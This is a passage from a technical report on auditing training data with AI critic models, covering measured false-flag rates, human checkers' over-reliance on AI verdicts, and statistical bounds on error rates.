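In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) instead had people check every item. FOLIO and MALLS are collections of English sentences paired with translations into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "all" and "some". GPT-4 wrote the MALLS translations, and the dataset's makers said people had checked 1,000 of them. FOLIO is at least partly human-curated.

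Two reviewers with training in logic examined all 275 items in FOLIO's validation split and the first 100 of the human-checked MALLS items. Each reviewed half, then checked the other's half. They disagreed about whether the original formula was correct on 9.1% of FOLIO items and 7% of MALLS items, and settled these cases by discussion. They found that the formula mistranslated the sentence in 117 FOLIO items (42.5%) and 42 MALLS items (42%). For example, the formula for a MALLS sentence stating that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities had the implication backwards, so it meant that every relaxing vacation must include both.

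The reviewers worked without seeing the models' outputs, so these rates do not depend on a critic's recall, but they do depend on what counts as one item. Some FOLIO items are whole stories of about six sentences, and one wrong sentence makes the whole story wrong. Brunello and colleagues calculate that if every wrong item contained only one wrong sentence, about 18% of FOLIO's sentences would be wrong, compared with 42.5% of its items. The same issue arises with chatbot answers, because a long answer contains more statements that could be wrong than a short one.

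The team then tested whether models could have directed the reviewers to the errors. A model judged each formula as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and the team simulated a perfect reviewer who left the items marked correct until last. With the best model, Gemma 4, the simulated reviewer needed to check about 20% of FOLIO to make 90% of its items correct, compared with 76% for someone checking the original data in random order. Part of that reduction comes from the model's own corrections, because the simulation replaced the formulas it flagged with its rewrites.

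Because people had checked every item, the ones that the model passed can also be assessed. Gemma marked about half of the items correct, and more than 97% of those were correct. In FOLIO, the wrong formulas that it passed therefore make up at most about 1.5% of all items, while 42.5% of all items have wrong formulas, which implies a recall of roughly 96%. This is far higher than the 9% in the HH-RLHF audit, but the tasks are very different. Whether a formula matches a sentence is usually a much more definite question than which of two chat replies is better.

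### Top-rated answers

No AI laboratory or data supplier appears to have published an audit of its own top-rated training data in 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is another experiment by Song and colleagues at Google, which used NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. They examined the 8,433 responses rated 4 out of 4 for helpfulness, which is scored separately from correctness.

Here the method flagged a response if showing it as an example made other top-rated responses less probable. It flagged 344 responses. For each, the researchers looked for a similar response that raters had scored below 2, and found 70 pairs. Gemini then judged whether the ratings in each pair contradicted each other, meaning that the two responses shared the same flaw or were equally good. It found a contradiction in 18 of the 70 pairs (25.7%), compared with 4 of 70 pairs (5.7%) drawn at random from the unflagged responses. In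 one of the 18 pairs, a student had asked for literature on road-reporting systems. The top-rated answer listed papers that Gemini considered fabricated, while a similar answer with unverifiable studies had scored 1.

Gemini could attribute a contradiction to the high rating, the low rating or both, so the 25.7% is not a confirmation rate for errors in top-rated answers. When the researchers repeated some of Gemini's verdicts on this dataset, it gave the same answer only 36 times out of 45. Even if all 18 contradictions came from undeserved top ratings, they would make up 0.2% of the 8,433 responses. The design keeps that share low because it can expose a bad top-rated answer only where a rater had marked down a similar one, so it misses errors that no rater caught.

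## How often critics find fault with correct work

Critics flag some correct outputs, so a critic's flag rate can be high even when almost all the work is correct. Mahmud (2026) found in *RTLReviewBench* that GPT-4.1 rejected 59% of a set of correct hardware designs. A developer therefore can't get an error rate from a critic's flag rate without knowing how often the critic flags correct work.

### Kinds of false flag

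An appendix to the CriticGPT paper includes a critique of two short Python functions, written by a participant in a security study, that encrypt and decrypt a string with a secret key. CriticGPT objected that the program imports its encryption library as "Crypto" instead of the library's preferred name, "Cryptodome", which risks a clash with an older, insecure library. It also objected that the program discards the authentication tag, a short code that lets the recipient detect tampering. It concluded that both issues needed fixing. McAleese and colleagues comment that at least one of these complaints is an invented flaw, but they don't say which.

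The complaint about the import is more likely to be the mistaken one. The pycryptodome library installs as Crypto by design, and a sister package uses the name Cryptodome. The complaint about the tag is true, since the functions cannot detect tampering. But the task asked only for encryption and decryption, so a rater could fairly say the complaint falls outside the task, though a security engineer would probably side with the critic.

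Critics can also overstate how serious a fault is. CriticGPT's critique of the file-opening function described the nitpick about read-only access as a possible source of vulnerabilities and ended with a demand that all the issues be addressed.

An invented flaw is a false flag however the developer defines an error. Whether a nitpick or an exaggerated complaint is a false flag depends on the severity threshold, and whether a demand for something that wasn't requested is one depends on how the checker reads the task. A critic's specificity therefore changes with the definition of an error, even if the critic and the outputs stay the same.

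Critics also invent flaws in outputs that really are faulty. The encryption program appears to have an obvious bug that neither complaint mentions. In Python 3, the library encrypts only bytes, but the function passes it a string. Flagging this output would be correct even if the stated reason were wrong. Mahmud audited 1,309 correct rejections of faulty hardware designs and found that 94% named the real defect. Among the rest, a human check confirmed that 48 were based on a defect that does not exist. The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, rejected 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

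When older models found fault with correct work, they seem to have most often invented a flaw. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct Python programs. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. Another 14.1% added a requirement that the task did not state, 13.2% claimed a mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" where "at most" was needed), and 11.7% misread the task. Complaints about speed or style were rare, perhaps because the models had to say whether the code met its requirement. At least one of the prompts also told them to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints. An open-ended request for criticism would probably produce more nitpicks.

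### Measured rates on correct work

Mahmud's test is one of the cleaner measurements because it pairs each correct item with a faulty version of the same design. It covers 114 small hardware designs in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each design has one specification and two versions of the code, one that passes a reference simulation and one that fails it. In 97 of the faulty versions the bugs are real mistakes by AI code generators, and engineers planted bugs in the other 17. A reviewer model saw the specification and one version, could not run a simulation, and had to judge the code correct or buggy, or abstain.

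Twelve reviewer models together rejected 325 of 1,368 correct designs (24%) and accepted 59 of 1,368 faulty ones (4%). Eleven of the models accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, so they differed mainly in how many correct designs they rejected. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of the correct designs, Gemini 3.1 Pro 5.3%, GPT-5.4 28.9% and GPT-4.1 58.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted no faulty designs but rejected 13.2% of the correct ones.

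Reviewers misapplied the rules of Verilog, invented requirements about timing or reset style, and rejected legal constructs from a newer dialect. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected a correct multiplier with a stated confidence of 0.98. Its stated reason was that the circuit would cut an intermediate number off at four bits, but Verilog's rules widen that number to eight.

Mahmud asked each of three models for five answers per item and took each model's majority verdict, but accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. All five answers agreed on 93% to 94% of items, so most of the mistakes were systematic. A developer who keeps only the flags a critic repeats would keep most of the false ones.

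The instructions had a much larger effect. Jin and Chen took more than 700 Python tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program, and gave five models three prompts of increasing length. The shortest asked only whether the code met the requirement. Another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program. GPT-4o rejected far more correct programs as the prompts grew:

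| Prompt | Correct programs rejected, HumanEval tasks | Correct programs rejected, MBPP tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 26.2% | 35.9% |
| Yes or no, with explanation | 58.5% | 74.1% |
| Yes or no, with explanation and fix | 73.2% | 87.9% |

On the MBPP tasks, the longest prompt almost eliminated the 19 cases in which GPT-4o had accepted a buggy program, but it raised the number of correct programs rejected from 184 to 451. On the HumanEval tasks, however, asking for an explanation slightly lowered wrong rejections for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Small 3.1, though also asking for a fix raised them above their original level. These models are all well behind the current frontier, so the percentages are weak evidence about a critic that a developer would use now.

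Mahmud's results seem to conflict with this, because asking some of the weaker models to reason step by step made them reject much less correct work. The difference is probably due to whether the verdict or the explanation comes first. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first. When Mahmud did the same with GPT-4.1, adding an instruction to trace the logic barely changed the rate of wrong rejections (61.4%, against 58.8% without it). Moving the explanation ahead of the verdict cut the rate to 33.3%, and making both changes cut it to 19.3%, but missed bugs rose from 1.8% to 8.8%.

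Models that give a verdict before explaining it sometimes contradict that verdict in the explanation. In 15 of Mahmud's responses, the explanation ended by contradicting the verdict. In Jin and Chen's data, 93% of GPT-4o's 61 self-contradictions were rejections whose explanations read like approvals. A developer who counts flags should therefore decide in advance whether the verdict or the text of the critique determines what counts as a flag.

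For code, a developer can remove many false flags automatically. Jin and Chen ran both the original program and the model's proposed fix on tests, and overturned the model's rejection if the original passed and the fix either changed nothing or broke something. Averaged over the five models, wrong rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, though slightly more bugs were accepted for some models. These figures somewhat overstate the method's usefulness, because it relies partly on the tests that come with each benchmark, and a developer with tests that good would have less need of a critic. The method also wouldn't work on most of the outputs in OpenAI's audit, because they were not code.

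### More complete critiques contain more false claims

In their 2024 work on CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues found the same trade-off: critics that invented bugs more often also caught more of the real ones. They plotted it as a curve across the search procedure's length settings, using bugs that people had already found in ChatGPT's code. As the average critique grew from two quoted passages to five, it became less likely to omit a serious problem and more likely to contain a nitpick or an invented flaw. They wrote that they did not know which point on the curve was best for people who label training data.

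Adjusting the length setting trades precision against completeness, but other changes can improve both. CriticGPT without the search was more precise and more complete than a version of ChatGPT trained with similar resources. Contractors working from CriticGPT's drafts made fewer false claims than the model alone at any setting with the same completeness. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own.

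The trade-off is worse for an audit of flawless-rated data than the curve suggests. An extra comment on faulty code may identify a real bug, but every comment on a correct output is wrong or trivial, and a single one is enough to flag the output. If a critic examines each statement in a correct answer and wrongly objects to 1% of them, independently, it will flag about 10% of correct answers that contain 10 statements (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 39% of those that contain 50. This calculation is rough because real objections are not independent, but Mahmud also found that the longer designs drew the most wrong rejections. A developer who measures the false-flag rate on short answers may therefore greatly underestimate it for long ones.

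### When errors are rare

Even a low false-flag rate can swamp the true flags if few outputs contain errors. As a share of all outputs, true flags make up Se × θ and false flags make up (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ). False flags are therefore the majority whenever

θ < (1 − Sp) / (1 − Sp + Se).

With the recall of 0.6 and specificity of 0.9 from the earlier example, the threshold is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. The true error rate in that example was 10%, so most of the flags were false.

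Content moderation provides a more extreme case. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules, using a language model to label a daily sample. In the paper's example, 0.1% of views are violations and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of the acceptable views. A million views would then include 1,000 violations and produce 999 false labels. About half of the positive labels would be false, and the estimated prevalence would be nearly double the true one.

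Dobi and colleagues point out that missed violations distort the estimate much less than false labels, which can multiply it several times over. A labeller that misses a tenth of the violations lowers the estimate by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false positives, while keeping recall above a set level. Errors in training data rated flawless are probably much more common than 0.1%, but false flags can still distort a raw flag rate more than missed errors do.

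The next table applies the formula to four of Mahmud's reviewers, assuming each would keep the same recall and false-flag rate when 10% or 2% of outputs are faulty. The recall and false-flag rates come from hardware designs, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and does not predict how these models would do on chatbot answers.

| Reviewer | False-flag rate | Recall | Flag rate at θ = 10% | True share of flags at θ = 10% | Flag rate at θ = 2% | True share of flags at θ = 2% |
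|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 96.5% | 11% | 86% | 4% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 100% | 22% | 46% | 15% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 96.5% | 36% | 27% | 30% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 98.2% | 63% | 16% | 60% | 3% |

On the same pool with 10% errors, the four critics' flag rates range from 11% to 63%. When the error rate falls to 2%, GPT-4.1's flag rate changes by only three points. Only Claude Haiku 5.5's flag rate follows the error rate at all closely, but almost half of its flags would still be false at a 2% error rate.

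Some false positives are close calls. When Pinterest's policy experts review false positives, they typically find borderline content and seldom anything plainly harmless. Pinterest still counts these cases as measurement errors because it measures violations of the written policy. An audit of training data must likewise use its written severity threshold to decide whether nitpicks count as errors.

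### When the "correct" label is wrong

All of these measurements depend on the supposedly correct work being correct, which is often doubtful. All 12 models rejected one of Mahmud's 114 supposedly correct designs. This reference design differed in one cell from the table of required outputs in its specification, but still passed the simulation. The models were right to reject it, so 12 of the 325 rejections counted as false were correct.

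Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches (code changes) that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. Each model reviewed each patch at three effort settings and could run the code. Unlike Mahmud's reviewers, these models accepted many wrong patches, at least 45% at every setting. They rejected between 6% and 20% of the 35 correct patches, depending on the setting. Overall, 27 of the 315 reviews of correct patches were rejections. Shen and colleagues then had two of the three models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, classify the claims in the 27 rejections.

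| What the rejection claimed | Rejections |
|---|---|
| A real defect that the official fix shares | 18 |
| A real defect outside what the task asked for | 5 |
| A real defect within the task | 1 |
| A defect that does not occur | 1 |
| Could not be verified | 2 |

The official fix is the change that Django's maintainers adopted, and the researchers' rules generally treated a patch as correct if it behaved the same way. The 18 rejections were mistakes by that standard, but many of them might count as correct in an audit meant to find any error in an output. Only one of the 27 was clearly an invented flaw. The sample is small, and two of the reviewers did the classification, which no person checked. Still, the results differ sharply from Jin and Chen's, in which unsupported claims about logic were the largest group. The Claude models' ability to run the code may explain much of the difference,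 because most of their rejections included an input and its result, or a command and its output.

Shen and colleagues also found mistakes in their own labels. They had started with 30 patches labeled correct, all of which passed both the benchmark's original tests and a stricter set. When they rechecked all 90 labels against written rules, they found that three of the 30 were wrong, because each failed on some input that the official fix handled but no test used. Eight other patches changed from wrong to correct. The apparent false-flag rate of the largest model, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, fell from 5 of 30 (17%) to 2 of 35 (6%). Those counts imply that Opus had rejected all three of the patches that turned out to be wrong.

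Such a recheck can easily favour the reviewer. If researchers re-examine only the labels that the reviewer disputes, every correction improves its score, and they miss cases where the reviewer agrees with a wrong label. Shen and colleagues therefore rechecked every label and set their rules before rescoring. They had already seen the results by then, so they also reported the figures under the original labels.

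### Specificity on flawless-rated data

These labelling problems are worse for flawless-rated outputs. Developers usually measure specificity by running the critic on items known to be correct, but nobody knows which flawless-rated outputs are correct. If a developer treats them all as correct, every flag counts as false. In the earlier example, the developer would measure a false-flag rate of 15%, the full flag rate, instead of the true 10%, and would conclude that the data contain no errors.

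A partly cleaned set gives a smaller error in the same direction. If 3% of the supposedly clean items still contain an error, the same critic appears to have a false-flag rate of 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.97, or 11.5%. A developer who corrects for false flags at that rate subtracts too many and underestimates θ. Borrowing a false-flag rate from a coding benchmark avoids this problem, but the critic may treat short programs and long chat answers very differently. Dobi and colleagues draw their validation items from the same random sample that produces the estimate. Here, that would mean having people thoroughly check a random sample of flawless-rated outputs, including those the critic passed.

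The audit's own results also constrain specificity. Suppose that human checkers judge every flag correctly and that the critic flags faulty outputs only for their actual faults. Then every unconfirmed flag is a false one, and the false-flag rate is

1 − Sp = f × (1 − v) / (1 − θ).

In the example, f × (1 − v) is 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09. The false-flag rate is therefore 9% if θ is close to zero, 10% if θ is 10%, and only about 13% if θ is as high as 30%, so the developer can get a fairly narrow range for specificity without a set of clean items. This isn't possible for OpenAI's audit. Its confirmation rate of 24% means the false-flag rate is at least 0.76 × f, but OpenAI did not publish f.

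## What human checking of a critique can and cannot settle

An audit's own results give a narrow range for specificity only if people judge every flag correctly. Checking each flag is the direct way to remove invented flaws, but checkers make mistakes. They may accept an invented or trivial problem (a false confirmation), often because the critique sounds convincing, or dismiss a real error (a wrongful rejection), perhaps because the explanation is hard to follow. The confirmation rate v does not measure how often either mistake occurs.

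### How often checkers agree

OpenAI gave no rate for the labeling mistakes its trainers made after seeing invented problems. It also warned that even an expert with a model's help may be unable to judge an extremely complex answer.

McAleese and colleagues found that contractors on the CriticGPT project agreed more about whether a critique named a given bug than about whether it contained a nitpick or had missed a severe problem. The contractors also disagreed more when they had no known bug as a reference.

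Reading alone may not be enough to check hard material. In another of the team's experiments, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition programming problem was correct, without running either. Their accuracy fell as the problems got harder, and critiques from an early critic gave no significant help. The team attributed this to the critic's failure to spot the bugs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people respond to a persuasive false claim.

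Experts also disagree with each other when they judge critiques. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), three expert developers labeled 60 comments by an AI code reviewer as a hit on a known bug, a valid suggestion or noise. Agreement between pairs of developers ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. In Kim and colleagues' study of criticisms of *Nature*-family papers, two scientists judged some of the same criticisms. They agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct and 59.9% on whether it was significant. Chance could explain much of the first figure, because the scientists accepted most criticisms. Two people who each said "correct" 85% of the time at random would agree on about 75%.

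Kim and colleagues asked about correctness first and about significance only if the criticism was correct. OpenAI's contractors answered a single question that combined the two, so their answers don't show how many of the rejected flags were invented and how many were true but minor.

### Raters who see a model's verdict

The best measurement of how a model's mistakes mislead raters comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people judge whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The reference labels were majority votes of three trained fact-checkers. For each sentence, an AI assistant, a fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

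The researchers compared ten groups of about 72 crowd workers. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection of the assistant's output. The comparison covered the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, and the assistant's verdict was right on only 60.5% of them.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the assistant was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
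|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. Raters who saw the verdict with its evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than unaided raters when the assistant was wrong. Adding a confidence score did not prevent this, and showing the verdict with only a confidence score also made raters worse.

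Showing raters evidence without the reasoning or the verdict was the only display that helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Raters who saw only search results, or arguments for and against the sentence, did not over-rely on the assistant but gained nothing from it. Showing only the verdict lowered accuracy when the assistant was wrong, though not significantly.

Other precautions worked less well. Raters still over-relied on the assistant despite a warning on every display that its output could be misleading and a bonus worth an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy. Practice improved the raters' unaided work, but in a later round the full display, including the confidence score, still cut accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, and the evidence-only display no longer helped.

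These numbers do not carry over directly to an audit. A wrong verdict in this experiment could mean calling a false sentence accurate, whereas a false flag always marks a correct output as flawed. The sentences were also unusually hard, and the raters were not specialists. Audits still raise concern because most flags are false when errors are rare, so checkers spend most of their time on cases where the critic is wrong.

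### Correcting the confirmation rate

The effect on an audit depends on two rates. Let s be the share of real errors among the flags that checkers confirm, and a the share of false flags that they confirm. Write ρ for the critic's precision, the share of flags that point to a real error. Real errors contribute ρs to the confirmation rate and false flags contribute (1 − ρ)a, so

v = ρs + (1 − ρ)a.

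Solving for ρ gives

ρ = (v − a) / (s − a).

OpenAI's confirmation rate was 0.24, and it published neither s nor a. The table shows what the formula gives for assumed values.

| False flags confirmed (a) | Real share of flags if s = 0.9 | Real share of flags if s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 34% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 29% |
| 0.10 | 17.5% | 23% |
| 0.15 | 12% | 16% |
| 0.24 | 0% | 0% |

If checkers confirm 90% of the flags that point to a real error (s = 0.9) and 10% of those that don't (a = 0.10), the audit's 24% confirmation rate implies that about 175 of every 1,000 reviewed flags point to a real error. Checkers would confirm about 157 of those and about 83 of the 825 false flags, so about a third of the 240 confirmed errors would not be real. With s at 0.9, the 24% overstates the real share once checkers confirm more than about 3% of false flags. Enough false confirmations can push the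 share of all outputs with a confirmed error above the true error rate θ.

The 24% confirmation rate limits how often checkers could have accepted false flags. It is a weighted average of the rates at which they confirmed real flags (*s*) and false ones (*a*), so *a* cannot exceed 0.24 unless checkers confirmed false flags more readily than real ones. The crowd workers in the DeepMind experiment were wrong about 55% of the time when they saw a wrong verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI's contractors must have been much harder to persuade, or the false claims were much easier to recognize as false.

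False confirmations matter less when most flags are real. Bianchi and colleagues confirmed 83.2% of flags in published machine-learning papers. If checkers confirm 90% of real errors (s = 0.9), raising the rate at which they confirm false flags (a) from 0 to 0.24 lowers the estimated share of real flags only from 92% to 90%. Wrongful rejections matter more here, so correcting for both kinds of mistake raises the estimate above 83.2%.

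*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the same correction for people who check whether a model's answers are right. Choi, Kuai and colleagues point out in the paper that without knowing how reliable the checkers are, one judgment per answer is generally not enough to determine the true rate, however many answers people check. The formula also assumes that s and a are the same for every flag, which is doubtful if long or technical critiques confuse checkers more often.

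### Controls for false confirmation

The most direct way to measure a is to slip false critiques in among the real ones and count how many the checkers confirm. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) used a method that could produce them, in which language models inserted one type of error at a time into accurate human critiques of video captions. Slipping in critiques that correctly describe a planted error would measure s in the same way.

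It is hard to make the false critiques as persuasive as the flaws the critic invents itself. If they are too crude, checkers will reject them and the estimate of a will be too low. Flaws the critic invented would be better material, provided the developer can prove them false, for example by running the code.

The number of planted critiques can limit the precision of the estimate more than the number of reviewed flags does. Suppose that checkers confirm 240 of 1,000 flags, 90 of 100 planted true critiques and 10 of 100 planted false ones. The estimated share of flags that are correct is then 17.5%, give or take about 7 percentage points by Choi and colleagues' approximation. Reviewing unlimited flags would only narrow that margin to about 6 points, while using 400 planted false critiques instead of 100 would narrow it to about 5. Even if checkers confirmed none of 100 planted false critiques,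 the rate at which they confirm false critiques could plausibly be as high as 3%, which is roughly where the 24% of flags they confirmed begins to overstate the share that are correct.

Some precautions reduce false confirmations without measuring them:

- **Hiding the source.** In their critique comparisons, McAleese and colleagues did not tell contractors whether a person or a model had written each critique. In an audit, every critique comes from the critic, so a developer would have to mix in human-written critiques in the same format.
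- **Judging before reading the claim.** For *Tampered ML* (2026), reviewers saw an original experiment design beside a version with a planted flaw and chose the sounder one. Only then did they learn what the flaw was and rate it valid, ambiguous or invalid. An auditor could similarly have checkers rate an output before showing them the critique, at the cost of more time per output.
- **Showing evidence without a verdict.** This worked in the DeepMind experiment, but it is harder to do with a critique, which is itself an accusation. A developer could show the quoted passage and a relevant source, and leave out the comment.
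- **Running or looking up the claim.** A checker can settle CriticGPT's complaint about the file-opening function by creating /safedir_old/passwords.txt and trying to open it. Where a critique disputes a date or a quotation, the checker can consult the source.

Running a test, where possible, is the strongest of these checks. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, some assigned to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a security hole. A single test showed that it did not. Mahmud likewise advises treating reviewers' explanations of hardware bugs as claims to verify and settling disagreements by simulation. A test that finds no failure is weaker evidence, since it may not include an input that would cause one.

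The audits of approved material used few of these controls.

| Audit | Who judged the flags | Did they see the critic's claim? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues, ChatGPT data | Contractors | Yes | Separate second ratings without critiques |
| Bianchi and colleagues, published papers | The researchers, one per paper | Yes | None for false confirmations; planted mistakes measured recall |
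| Song and colleagues, HH-RLHF labels | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No written critique; it saw a contradicting record | Randomly chosen records for comparison |
| Brunello and colleagues, logic translations | Two reviewers with training in logic | No | Each reviewer checked the other's half |

None of the four teams reported planting false critiques, so none measured the value of *a*. The comparison groups are only a partial substitute. Gemini faulted 18.4% of randomly chosen labels, but some of those labels were actually wrong. The second contractors' 6% has the same problem, and those contractors had no critique that could mislead them.

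### When competent raters disagree

The correction treats every flag as either real or false, so when two checkers disagree about one, at least one of them is wrong. Some flags don't fit that assumption. For example, CriticGPT flagged the encryption program for discarding its authentication tag, and a rater and a security engineer could reasonably disagree about whether that is a real error.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where the criteria allow more than one reasonable rating. An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), separates three reasons why ratings vary. Raters may interpret the task differently, they may lapse in attention, or the form may force them to pick one option when they consider several reasonable. Of these,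 only lapses in attention are errors that s and a could describe.

*PremiseCheck* (2026) reports that many of the criticisms Kim and colleagues' experts had marked incorrect contained errors of judgment but no factual mistake. Two of its authors independently sorted 178 criticisms marked incorrect into factual and other errors, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.70. People can apply the distinction fairly consistently, though not perfectly.

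Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every option they consider reasonable. In an audit, a checker could answer "error", "not an error" or both. Suppose checkers answer only "error" for 15 of 100 flags, only "not an error" for 70, and both for the other 15. The share of flags that point to an error is then between 15% and 30%, depending on whether those marked with both answers count as errors. If checkers must choose one answer, where the result falls in that range depends on which way they lean, and a checker who has just read a confident critique may well lean towards "error".

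The developer still has to decide how to count the disputed flags. Guerdan and colleagues treat an item as positive when the share of raters who would choose a given option reaches some cutoff, such as half, and they call the cutoff a policy decision. The developer should include this cutoff in the written severity threshold before anyone sees the results.

Discussion can help checkers sort out their disagreements. Brunello and colleagues' reviewers settled all their disagreements about logic translations this way, which is plausible when one person has misread a formula. If both checkers still hold their view after an explanation, a third checker's casting vote produces a single label, but the other reading may still be reasonable.

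## Why confirmed errors give a lower bound, and when they do not

Human checkers can establish how many of the critic's flags point to a real error, but they miss any errors in the outputs it didn't flag. An audit that checks only flags therefore usually gives a lower bound on the true error rate θ. This bound can still be too high, most easily when errors are rare.

### Splitting the error rate in two

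The critic flags a share f of the flawless-rated outputs and leaves the remaining 1 − f alone. Suppose for now that checkers never make mistakes and notice any error in a flagged output, even one that the critic did not mention. Then a share v of the flagged outputs and a share m of the unflagged outputs contain an error, so

θ = f·v + (1 − f)·m.

In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, θ is 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.85 × 0.047, or about 0.10. The first term, f·v, is the share of outputs with confirmed errors. Since m cannot be negative, θ is at least f·v.

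Checking more flags does not improve this minimum, because even a developer who reviews every flag learns the exact value of v but nothing about m. The table uses OpenAI's confirmation rate of 24%, an assumed flag rate of 50% and a pool of 10,000 outputs.

| Unflagged error rate m | Errors confirmed | Errors in unflagged outputs | True error rate θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 0 | 12% |
| 5% | 1,200 | 250 | 14.5% |
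| 20% | 1,200 | 1,000 | 22% |

An audit that checked only flags would produce the same data in all three cases.

Economists worked on the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when health authorities tested few people and chose mainly those with symptoms. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) notes that Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population by 6 April 2020. With no assumption about untested people, the possible infection rates covered a range more than 99 percentage points wide. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) gives the worst-case range for the infection rate as running from the share of the population with a positive test to 1. For an audit, the equivalent range runs from f·v to 1. If the checkers are always right, the top of the range drops to f·v + (1 − f), which is 62% in the table's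 example.

A useful upper limit requires an assumption about the unflagged outputs. Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to have the infection than tested people. An audit can similarly assume that unflagged outputs contain errors no more often than flagged ones, so m is at most v. Then θ is also at most v, and the range in the example narrows to between 12% and 24%. If the checkers were accurate, OpenAI's 24% would then be an upper limit on the error rate.

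The assumption that flagged outputs are at least as likely to contain errors as unflagged ones is reasonable if the critic's flags are better than random, but a critic can be better than random on one kind of task and useless on another. Suppose it comments mostly on code, which it was trained on, and rarely on obscure historical questions, where raters also miss most errors. The unflagged outputs could then have the higher error rate.

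Stoye also shows how to use a stronger assumption, that the odds of being tested are at least κ times as high for infected people as for others. In the example, θ is at most about 19% if the odds of a flag are at least twice as high for faulty outputs as for correct ones, and at most about 15% if they are at least five times as high. A developer would still need evidence for the value of κ.

### What the bound requires

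The bound covers all flawless-rated outputs only if the critic reads all of them or a random sample. If a developer runs the critic only on coding tasks, the bound applies only to coding tasks. McAleese and colleagues described their material as a large subset without explaining how they chose it. If checkers review only some of the flags, those must also be a random sample, so checkers can't start with the best-scoring critiques. A random sample can still overstate the error share by chance. If checkers confirm errors in 24 of 200 sampled outputs, the confirmed share is 12%, but the usual 95% interval goes down to about 7.5%, which is the safer minimum to quote.

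The severity threshold for errors must not drop. If checkers gradually start accepting smaller problems, they will confirm errors that do not meet the stated definition, and the confirmed share can exceed θ. If they become stricter, the bound is lower but still valid. A developer may also change what counts as a flag without invalidating the bound, because accurate checkers confirm only real errors however many outputs they receive.

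Real checkers are not always accurate, so the last requirement is that they must not falsely confirm more outputs than the audit misses. As before, ρ is the critic's precision, and checkers confirm a share s of the real errors it flags and a share a of its false flags. The confirmed share is then f·ρ·s + f(1 − ρ)a, while the true error rate is f·ρ + (1 − f)m. The first is no larger than the second when

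f(1 − ρ)a ≤ fρ(1 − s) + (1 − f)m.

The left side covers correct outputs that checkers wrongly mark as faulty. The right side covers real errors that checkers dismiss, plus those the critic never flagged.

### When the bound fails

As calculated earlier, if checkers confirm 90% of real errors and 10% of false flags, OpenAI's 24% confirmation rate implies a precision of 17.5%. If the critic flags 5,000 of 10,000 outputs, 875 of the flagged outputs contain an error, but checkers confirm 1,200, or 12% of all outputs.

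If only 2% of the unflagged outputs contain an error, they add 100 errors to the 875, so θ is 9.75% and the supposed minimum of 12% is too high. In this example, 12% is a valid minimum only if at least 6.5% of the unflagged outputs contain an error. A critic that finds more of the errors leaves fewer in the unflagged outputs to offset the checkers' false confirmations.

The condition can also be written with the critic's recall and specificity:

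(1 − θ)(1 − Sp)a ≤ θ(1 − Se·s).

In the earlier example, the critic has recall of 0.6 and specificity of 0.9. If checkers confirm 90% of the real errors it flags and the error rate θ is 10%, the confirmed share is a lower bound unless they also confirm more than about half of the false flags. If θ is 2%, it stops being a lower bound once they confirm more than about 9% of the false flags. The confirmed share is therefore least reliable as a lower bound when the data has the fewest errors.

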